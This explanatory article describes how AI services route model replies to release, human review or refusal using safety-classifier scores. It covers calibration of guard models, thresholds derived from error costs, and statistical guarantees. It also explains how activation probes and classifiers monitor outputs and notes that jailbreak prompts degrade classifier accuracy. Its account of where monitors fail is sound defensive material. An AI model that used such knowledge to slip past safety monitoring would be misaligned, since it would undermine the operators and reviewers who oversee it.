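# Confidence-based routing of AI outputs to release, human review or refusal, and the use of review decisions to retrain safety classifiers

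## How an output is scored, released, reviewed or refused

AI services use confidence-based routing to decide what happens to each reply their models write. A separate model, usually a smaller one, reads the user's request, the reply or the whole conversation and estimates how likely the text is to break the service's safety policy. The service compares this score with limits its operators set in advance. It releases the reply if the score is low and refuses if the score is very high. For scores in between, it may run a second automatic check, pass the request to a weaker model or ask a person. Operators can then store the person's decision and train the next scoring model on it. This creates a feedback loop, because the scores determine which cases people see, and their decisions shape later scores.

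Social media companies built this arrangement during the 2010s to moderate posts. Classifiers removed the clearest violations, moderators judged uncertain or reported posts, and the moderators' decisions became training data. AI companies later adopted it. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes using "a mix of reviewers and automated systems" to find misuse and act on it.

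### One reply, from request to label

Engineers call the scoring model a safety classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how developers build the traditional kind. They collect thousands of examples, label them safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train the classifier on the result. The classifier isn't trained on the policy itself, so changing the policy requires new examples and retraining. The article also announces two freely downloadable classifiers that instead read the policy with the text each time and reason about how it applies. This makes the policy easy to change but each judgment slower and more expensive. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models, which is one reason reviewers' decisions remain worth collecting.

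A traditional classifier returns a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1, which operators read as the probability that the item violates the policy. The accuracy of that reading depends on the classifier's calibration, which is how closely its scores match the actual frequency of violations.

Either a pharmacology student or a poisoner might ask a chatbot how a certain plant toxin stops the heart. Scoring can begin before the model writes anything. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for Anthropic's most capable public models, classifiers run on every request. They cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a web page the model opens can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

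If the toxin question passes, the service can keep scoring while the model writes its reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word, for patterns suggesting that harmful text is about to appear. When the classifiers detect such a pattern, the service stops sending words to the user while a separate check examines the content. The service then blocks the reply or lets it continue.

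The service decides how to treat an item by comparing its score with set thresholds. For example, the release threshold might be 0.2 and the refusal threshold 0.9 (both figures are invented). If the reply about the toxin scores 0.05, the user receives it without noticing the check.

The service refuses at 0.97. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, explains that a refusal reaches the developer's program as an ordinary, successful response with a refusal marker and usually a policy category, such as "bio" or "cyber". The refusal can come before any output or partway through a reply, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text.

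Some services use a fallback, answering a flagged request with a less capable model instead of refusing it. In Claude's apps, Anthropic by default reruns a blocked biology question on one of its Opus models, shows the user a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. A student asking how a toxin works would probably still get an explanation, while someone seeking expert help with a weapon would get it from a less capable model. Anthropic does not use a fallback for every category, and it blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning without rerunning them.

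A score of, say, 0.6 falls in the review band between the two thresholds, where a person decides. The service puts the exchange in a queue, and a reviewer reads it alongside the written policy and records whether it violates the policy. This stored verdict is called a review label. Engineers treat it as the correct answer for that exchange when they next train or test the classifier.

This is the textbook version of the circuit. In a large chat service, however, the human reviewer almost never decides while the user is waiting.

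### Review before release and review after release

Review before release holds an output back until someone has judged it. This can prevent the harm altogether, but it makes the user wait. Review after release starts when it is too late to withhold the output from the user. If the reviewer finds a violation, the service can still act on the account, or use the finding to improve the classifier, the policy or the model.

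In 2026 Utah began a pilot that uses physician review both before and after release. An AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Real-time review can stop an error before it reaches the patient, but by the time of a retrospective review the prescription may already have been filled, and the physician can only correct the error afterward. A newer Utah pilot lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

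Users expect a chat reply within seconds, so it can't wait for human review the way a prescription can wait an hour for a physician. Volume is also an obstacle. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Large chat services therefore let machines make the immediate decision and bring people in mostly afterwards.

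OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this division of labour for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then assess them in light of the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. The staff decide whether the activity breaks policy, suggests that the user may commit violence, needs closer human review or can be dismissed. OpenAI bans accounts for serious violations, notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and hears appeals. These measures all apply to the user or the account, and none withdraws a reply that ChatGPT has already given.

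Human review can also come after a refusal. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a process in which filters block a response that looks unsafe, the block triggers automated review, and human review follows "when needed". If a reviewer eventually finds that the question about the plant toxin was harmless, the student has probably looked the answer up elsewhere by then, but the correction helps the next person who asks something similar.

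Microsoft's documentation on abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI, its service for selling businesses access to OpenAI's models, comes closest to explicitly describing routing by confidence. Flagged prompts and replies may first go to an automated reviewer, which can itself be a language model. A person may step in when the automated review "does not meet applicable confidence thresholds" in a complex case, or when no automated reviewer is available. Microsoft's employees then confirm or correct the classification. Here too, the consequences affect the customer's access. Microsoft emails the customer, usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend the service if the abuse is severe or continues. Customers who handle very sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

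Automated checks can also run before or after an output is released. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, explains that the company may delay a reply to a user under suspicion while it runs additional automated checks. If the reply fails them, the user sees no text. In other circumstances, OpenAI runs its slower reasoning classifier alongside or after the reply, so that ordinary users do not have to wait, and intervenes if the classifier finds something unsafe. Action against accounts can also be automatic. Under the developer guide, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels first gets an error and a warning email, then loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

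It is hard to establish from what the companies publish how often a person reviews anything. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra accounts past certain risk thresholds may receive deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", manual review. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, says that reviewers audit the automated systems and decide edge cases, but it also gives no numbers for either task.

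The companies disclose more about how an item reaches a reviewer. In its work against child sexual exploitation, OpenAI's experts review material only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). For content violations in general, user reports are another route to review, according to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, the Italian edition of its moderation page. But few people report a chatbot for a harmful answer they requested, so what reviewers see of private conversations depends heavily on what the classifier flags and on its errors.

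### Why most flagged outputs are harmless

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a harmless item and a false negative when it fails to flag a violation. Operators can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and their choice depends on the harm they fear. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

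Four quantities describe how a classifier performs on a given stream of traffic:

- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that violates the policy.
- Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and a classifier can look excellent on one and poor on the other. An invented service makes the difference visible. It produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 1 in 1,000 violates the policy. Its classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day the outputs divide as follows:

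| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless outputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All outputs | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier's precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%, so it flags about eleven harmless outputs for every violation it catches. If the service refused everything flagged, it would block 9,990 harmless outputs a day. If it sent everything flagged to reviewers instead, they would spend most of their time confirming that outputs were harmless.

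The cause is the rarity of violations. This classifier is 90 times as likely to flag a violation as it is to flag a harmless output (90% against 1%). But harmless outputs outnumber violations by 999 to 1, and a small fraction of a very large group comes to more than a large fraction of a very small one. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

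With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 91% if 1 output in 10 were a violation, 48% at 1 in 100, and below 1% at 1 in 10,000. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence of violations in the data. Developers often test classifiers on collections in which violations are common. On a test set that was half violations, this classifier's precision would be 99%.

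Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The classifier labels 99% of the day's outputs correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 99.9% correctly while catching no violations.

Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 violations, precision would rise only to about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 47%, because false alarms would fall from 9,990 to 999. For rare harms, most of the gain in precision has to come from flagging fewer harmless outputs.

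Even at 8% precision, the classifier is useful because it narrows a million outputs to fewer than 11,000 while keeping nine-tenths of the violations. A flagged output is about 80 times as likely to be a violation as one picked at random, so a flag is a reasonable trigger for a closer look. It is still a poor basis for punishing anyone, because most flagged outputs are not violations. The 100 missed violations are much harder to find. Someone reading the 989,110 released outputs at random would have to read about 9,900, on average, for each violation found.

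## What a classifier's confidence score means

The way classifiers produce scores does not guarantee that a reply scored 0.6 has a 60% chance of violating the policy.

### Where scores come from

Engineers usually build a traditional classifier by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model. For each text the classifier computes a number z, called a logit, which can take any value and is higher for texts that resemble known violations. The sigmoid function then converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1:

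score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives 0.95. One classifier can return several scores. For example, OpenAI's free moderation model returns a separate score for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

Many newer classifiers, known as guard models, are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before producing the word, the model computes a logit for every word it could use. Engineers take the logits of the two verdicts and ignore the rest, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe:

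score = e^(z_unsafe) ÷ [e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)]

If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 and the logit for "safe" is 1, the score is 0.73.

Engineers can also ask a language model to state its confidence. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with using the model's word probabilities. The open model QwQ-32B classified texts and gave its confidence from 0 to 100, and each threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless items. When the model gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, word probabilities caught 30.6% of violations and stated confidence caught 10.0%. On five of the nine datasets, stated confidence caught none. The two methods ranked items similarly, but the model stated too few distinct confidence values to allow a precise threshold.

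A linear probe takes activations from inside the monitored model, multiplies each by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) writes this raw score as z = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w the weights and b the constant. To train a probe, engineers record the model's activations on labelled prompts, fit the weights, and test them on prompts they held back. *Undercurrent* (2026) demonstrates this on GPT-2, a small, old language model, using online comments labelled toxic or harmless. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop, and the resulting probe scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 82% to 85% of the time. The researchers did not test the probe's calibration.

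Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the monitored model already computes, which makes them a good candidate for the first stage of a cascade. Their scores can jump from word to word, so the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) smooths them across consecutive tokens to prevent a single suspicious word from stopping a reply.

Engineers can train several classifiers for the same task, called an ensemble, and average their scores. The spread of the scores measures how much the classifiers disagree. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), for example, includes the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities in its uncertainty estimate.

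### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. For a safety classifier's score s, perfect calibration means:

P(violation | score = s) = s, for every value of s

Few items share exactly the same score, so analysts group scores into ranges, or bins, and compare the average score in each bin with the actual share of violations. The invented service with 1,000,000 outputs and 1,000 violations a day might have these results, if its classifier flags everything above 0.2:

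| Score | Outputs | Violations | Average score | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.2 | 989,110 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6,890 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 3,000 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of items in each bin:

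(0.989 × 0.01) + (0.007 × 0.29) + (0.003 × 0.60) + (0.001 × 0.45) ≈ 0.014

The error is only 1.4% because 99% of the outputs are in the lowest bin, where the scores are nearly right. For the 10,890 flagged outputs alone, the error is 39%. A reviewer who trusted a score of 0.70 would expect seven violations in every ten outputs with that score but find one. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 60% here.

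Most published studies apply the same formula to the classifier's confidence in its predicted label and compare that confidence with its accuracy. A score of 0.05 then counts as 95% confidence in "safe".

Setting a confidence cutoff without checking calibration can send many correct outputs to human review. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, trained a factory-inspection model to sort images of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect, and decided in advance to send any image with confidence below 0.90 to a person. The model classified 268 of 270 test images correctly, but the rule sent 237 of the 270 to human review. Between 0.60 and 0.90, the model's average confidence was about 80% and its accuracy was 100%. The published figures for three confidence ranges give a calibration error of about 19%, all of it from confidence that was too low.

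Both mistakes were among the 14 images with confidence below 0.60. A cutoff of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews instead of 237, but two mistakes are far too few to justify using that cutoff in a factory.

### How well safety classifiers are calibrated

Safety classifiers tend to be overconfident. Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on public datasets of prompts and replies. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most of the predictions they plotted had confidence above 90%. A rule that sent only predictions below 90% to human review would leave most of those predictions unreviewed, including many of the models' mistakes.

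WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4%. Errors differed widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. WildGuard's error also varied with the model that wrote the replies. For replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, it was 9.2% when Qwen wrote them and 37.3% when Koala did.

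Guo and colleagues suggest one reason why neural networks in general become overconfident. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still improve its measured performance by making those correct answers more confident. The extra confidence carries over to new examples, where more of the answers are wrong.

Newer guard models still have this problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of them, including their own LLaDA-Guard, in *Safety Reconstructed*. Their results for six models show how little we can infer about a model's calibration from its ranking ability. The ranking measure here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds.

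| Guard model | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 87.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 84.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 94.1 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 81.4 |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but had the second-worst calibration of these six. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be under each label, "safe" or "unsafe", and compares the two, while the others predict the label word itself. When the conventional guard models were given prompts a little at a time, their confidence often jumped to near certainty at a single suspicious phrase, such as "credit card details".

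These figures are best compared within a single study, because differences in setup can apparently matter as much as differences between models. For Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution, Liu and colleagues found an error of 13.9%, while Lek and colleagues found 7.7%.

Written reasoning can make scores less useful even when it improves accuracy. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and ran it with and without reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 40.0% of violations without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, a version without fine-tuning first gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning.

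*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. If scores from 0.2 to 0.9 triggered human review, such a classifier would send almost nothing to reviewers. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3%. When it referred the least confident half of cases elsewhere, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Middling scores can therefore identify the cases that most need a second opinion, if the classifier produces enough of them.

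A second model that judges whether the first is right has the same weakness. The best such combination in *CorrectGuard* (2026) had an average calibration error of about 21% on 13 datasets kept out of its training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) retrained guard models to respond consistently to the meaning of a text, which cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on one dataset. The larger model's error was still about 23%.

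There is less evidence for commercial classifiers. Liu and colleagues left them out because outsiders could not simply interpret their scores as probabilities. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI designed the scores of its 2024 moderation model to represent the probability of a violation, so that developers can keep their thresholds when a new model arrives. OpenAI's 2026 information sheet for the model reports how well it ranks content in each category but gives no calibration error, so developers who rely on the probabilities need to check them on their own traffic.

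### Rescaling the scores

Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining the classifier. The simplest method, temperature scaling, adjusts every score with one number, T:

1. Collect labelled items that the classifier did not train on.
2. Take the logit of each item. If only the score s is available, the logit is ln[s ÷ (1 − s)].
3. Divide the logits by T and convert them back to scores. Find the T that makes the scores fit the labels best, using a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily.
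4. Use the same T for all future items.

A temperature T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling on an image classifier and reduced its calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. The calibration error of Na's guard fell from 4.3% to 1.5%.

The invented service needs a different correction, because its scores are too high throughout. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 would fall to 0.81, which is an improvement, but a score of 0.01 would rise to 0.09. Platt scaling can correct this because it also shifts the logits up or down:

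new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

Engineers fit a and b to labelled data the same way they fit T. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a = 1/T and b = 0. For the invented service, setting a = 1 and b = −3 changes scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.49, 0.10 and 0.02, close to the actual shares of 50%, 10% and 1.5%.

The thresholds must change when the scores do. The old refusal threshold of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.31 on the new scale. If the operators lower it to 0.31, the service refuses the same outputs as before, but they now know that the lowest-scoring of these has only about a 31% chance of being a violation. If they leave it at 0.9, the service will refuse only outputs that used to score above 0.99.

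Neither method can correct a wrong ranking, because both keep the scores in the same order (as long as a is positive). A harmless question that scores higher than a real violation still does after rescaling. Such mistakes are common with harmless text that sounds dangerous. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts. Lek and colleagues found that WildGuard misclassified 23% of a similar set, which includes questions such as "how to kill a mosquito". Correcting these mistakes requires a better classifier, usually one trained on more examples of the texts it confuses.

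Rescaling can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled data used for rescaling come from the same source as the data the classifier will face. Liu and colleagues tested rescaling when the sources differ. They fitted a temperature for Llama Guard on XSTest, where it cut the calibration error from 20.5% to 9.4%. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the same temperature reduced the error only from 68.1% to 66.7%. An error that large means that the model had confidently labelled most of the harmful requests safe. Temperature scaling can move those scores towards 0.5 but not past it. For MD-Judge, a temperature fitted on different data raised the average error from 11.4% to 14.5%.

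Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labelled data. It measures how strongly a guard model favours each verdict when the input is blank and corrects later scores for that preference. This improved most of the models' scores for prompts but raised WildGuard's average error from 14.4% to 24.1%. Even a correction that works can become inaccurate later, because a given score means something different when violations become more or less common.

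### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A middling score may mean that the case is ambiguous. Suppose half the people who ask how a plant toxin stops the heart are students and half are planning a poisoning, and the policy prohibits only the second group's requests. If they all use the same words, the correct score for the text is 0.5, and training on more labelled copies of the question would not change it. To do better, the service needs either information from outside the text, such as the rest of the conversation, or a policy that depends less on the user's intentions.

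A middling score may also mean that the training data contained few examples like the message being scored. The message might be in a language that was rare in the training data, or use slang that never appeared there. Labeling more messages like it would help, because the classifier could learn whether they are usually harmless.

In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into a system for dividing decisions between people and AI. They call the first problem aleatoric ambiguity and the second epistemic uncertainty, and separate both from systematic bias, a consistent difference between the model's decisions and people's. The system refers a case to a person when an automatic decision is too risky. It also requests the human answers that would be most informative about similar cases, and uses each one to adjust its later scores. In tests on four datasets,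 it needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the methods they compared it with. But they assume that the person is always right, which is least plausible when the case is ambiguous.

A single score near 0.5 cannot show whether a message is ambiguous or the classifier lacked relevant training data, but the scores from an ensemble of classifiers sometimes can. If five classifiers score a message 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the message is probably ambiguous. If they score it 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to score it. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because classifiers trained on the same examples can have the same gaps.

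Classifiers sometimes give unfamiliar text a score near 0 or 1 instead of a middling one. A system that released outputs scoring below 0.2 would have released Llama Guard's confident mistakes on HarmBench without human review.

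## How the thresholds for release, review and refusal are set

The invented service's thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9 were arbitrary. Operators can choose better ones by estimating the loss from each possible decision and choosing the decision with the smallest loss.

### Working out thresholds from costs

When a classifier can leave a case to someone else, engineers say it has a reject option. "Reject" here means that the classifier declines to judge an item, not that the service refuses it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to work that Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

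Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives an output a probability p of violating the policy. Let L be the loss from releasing a violation, B the cost of blocking a harmless output, and R the cost of one human review. If the reviewer is always right, the average cost of each decision is:

| Decision | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Release | p × L |
| Refuse | (1 − p) × B |
| Review | R |

Review is cheaper than release when p is above R/L, and cheaper than refusal when p is below 1 − R/B. It is therefore the best choice when:

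R/L < p < 1 − R/B

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so we can measure them in units of one review. Let R = 1, B = 5 and L = 100. The review band then runs from 0.01 to 0.80. Releasing an output with a 0.5% chance of being a violation costs 0.5 on average, which is less than a review. At 50%, release would cost 50 and refusal 2.5, so review has the lowest cost. At 90%, refusal costs 0.5, which is again less than a review. The release threshold is so low because releasing a violation costs 100 times as much as a review.

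A review band exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which requires:

R < LB ÷ (L + B)

With these costs, the limit on the cost of a review is 4.76. If a review cost 5, the service would never use one and would need just one threshold, at the probability where release and refusal have the same expected cost. That probability is B ÷ (L + B), or about 0.048, so the service would refuse even an output with only a 5% chance of being a violation.

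R includes the user's wait as well as the reviewer's pay. In a chat service, the wait alone can push R above the limit, which helps explain why large services rarely hold a reply for human review. Review after release avoids the wait but prevents only part of the harm, for example by stopping the user's next request. If it prevented a tenth of the loss, a review with R = 1 would be worthwhile only above p = 0.10, compared with 0.01 for review before release.

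### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they release 10% of the violations they see and refuse 5% of the harmless outputs (invented figures, like the costs). The average cost of a review becomes:

R + 0.10pL + 0.05(1 − p)B = 1 + 10p + 0.25(1 − p)

Comparing this with the costs of release and refusal gives a much narrower review band, from about 0.014 to 0.25. Missed violations account for nearly all of the change. At p = 0.5, refusal still costs 2.5, but a review now costs about 6.1, because reviewers miss one violation in ten, which adds an average loss of 5. When an output is quite likely to be a violation, refusing it is better than risking that a reviewer will release it. Even if reviews were free, the upper end of the band would rise only to 0.32. If reviewers made only the opposite mistake, refusing 5% of harmless outputs, the band would stay close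 to its original size, from 0.012 to 0.79.

We can check the result against the invented service's daily traffic. The service's scores are too high, so the table below uses the actual number of violations in each score range, along with the costs and reviewer errors above.

| Score | Release all | Review all | Refuse all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.2 | 10,000 | 1,237,000 | 4,945,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 10,000 | 9,600 | 34,000 |
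| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30,000 | 6,700 | 13,500 |
| Above 0.9 | 50,000 | 6,100 | 2,500 |

The cheapest policy releases the lowest range, reviews the two middle ranges and refuses the highest. It costs about 28,800 a day, compared with 36,000 for the best policy without reviewers. Most of the saving comes from reviewing outputs scored between 0.5 and 0.9. Between 0.2 and 0.5, review is only slightly cheaper than release, so a small rise in the cost of review would make release the cheaper option.

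The arbitrary thresholds are nearly right for these costs. The band from 0.014 to 0.25 corresponds to scores from 0.22 to 0.87 on the service's original scale. But an operator who applied the formula's results to the original scores without converting them would refuse everything scored above 0.25. That would include most flagged outputs, even though only about 1 in 12 flagged outputs is a violation.

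### Why each kind of harm needs its own thresholds

An insult and instructions for a weapon may break the same policy, but releasing them does not cause the same loss. If we keep B = 5, R = 1 and the same reviewer errors, the thresholds change with L as follows:

| Example of a violation | L | Release below | Refuse above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insult | 5 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Dangerous advice | 100 | 0.014 | 0.25 |
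| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | 100,000 | 0.000014 | 0.0004 |

For the weapon, the service should refuse an output even when the chance of a violation is 1 in 2,000. Almost everything it blocks near that threshold will be harmless, and Anthropic deliberately accepts such false positives in what it calls its safety margin. The formula also requires more precise scores here than the classifier can probably produce, since few operators could establish whether a score of 0.0004 really means 4 violations in 10,000. Blocking nearly all biology questions, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, avoids the need for such precision.

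B also varies, because refusing to tell someone what to do after an accidental overdose does more damage than refusing to write a limerick. If B rises from 5 to 50 while L stays at 100, the review band becomes 0.04 to 0.81, and the service refuses much less often.

Separate thresholds also make it easier to adapt one classifier to several policies. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) studies moderation services that return a score for each feature of a post, such as a weapon, a rude gesture or a person who appears to be underage. What counts as a violation varies by country and product. The paper's method searches for the combination of thresholds that best reproduces a given policy, so a platform can change its policy without relabelling its data and retraining the classifier.

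Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even though putting figures on harm is uncomfortable and people will disagree about them. Let L be the harm of releasing a violation and B the harm of blocking a harmless item. If a service without reviewers refuses everything above a threshold t, its choice makes sense only if L/B = (1 − t)/t. A calibrated threshold of 0.9 therefore implies that blocking a harmless item is nine times as bad as releasing a violation. Operators who think that ratio is too high should use a lower threshold.

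### Why extra review brings smaller gains

Some operators start with a fixed number of reviewers instead of a price per review. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within that limit.

A review budget is best used on the items where review is expected to prevent the most loss. If both kinds of error carry a loss of 1, a perfect review of an item with probability p prevents an average loss of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. This amount is greatest at p = 0.5, so reviewers should take the items closest to 0.5 first. With the unequal losses above (L = 100 and B = 5), it is greatest at p = 0.048. In both cases, the gains shrink as the budget grows because the added reviews cover items with a smaller expected loss from an automatic decision.

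Muric and Minton measured these gains in simulations of 10,000 items, trying 900 pairs of thresholds and repeating each simulation 100 times. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1. With a fifth of the items under review, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93. Further review brought smaller and smaller improvements. Precision rose quickly with a little review and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually.

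They also applied the method to scores from their own system for matching records that refer to the same person or organisation. The estimated F1 was above 0.985 with less than 3% of pairs under review, because the system was very confident about most pairs. But they didn't have the correct answers for these pairs and calculated F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated, so an overconfident system would get an equally high estimate.

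The shape of these curves is more useful to a safety team than the numbers, because about half the items in the main simulation were positives, whereas violations are rare in ordinary traffic. Reviewing a fifth of outputs would mean 200,000 reviews a day for a service that produces a million. The simulations also assumed perfect reviewers. They never set the upper threshold below 0.5, so they could not have found the band from 0.014 to 0.25. The paper's formal objective counts only the violations caught, so a system could maximise it by refusing everything. F1 avoids this problem by also penalising false positives.

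### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, and safety classifiers' scores often are not. Operators can instead set a threshold directly from labelled examples. They need to track coverage, the share of items the system decides without a person, and risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk too. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Na's error rates with half the cases referred elsewhere and with none referred give two points on such a curve.

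The obvious method is to label a few hundred items and choose the threshold that just meets the target risk on them. But a threshold that barely passes on a small sample may have passed by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, allow for luck in the following procedure:

1. Choose a maximum risk, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, also 10% in their experiments.
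2. Collect a calibration set of items with human labels. Theirs usually had 500.
3. Start with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999. Count the items that pass it and the model's mistakes among them.
4. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count. With 5 mistakes in 100 items, the observed rate is 5%, but this upper bound is about 9%.
5. Lower the threshold in small steps until the bound exceeds the maximum risk, then use the last threshold that passed.

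In step 4, a sixth mistake would push the bound just above 10%, and the threshold would fail. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the overall chance of a bad choice at 10%, however many thresholds the operator tries.

Jung and colleagues tested this on models that chose the better of two texts, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the majority of human judges. They used a cascade in which the small model Mistral-7B decided when it was confident enough and otherwise passed the pair to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If GPT-4 was not confident either, the system gave no answer. For summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the results over 1,000 random splits of the data were:

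| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its stated probability is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold that just passed on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the procedure above | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The obvious method failed more than half the time, while the guarantee reduced coverage only slightly. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the cascade met its 85% target in 91.0% of splits. It decided 63.2% of the pairs and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of those decisions.

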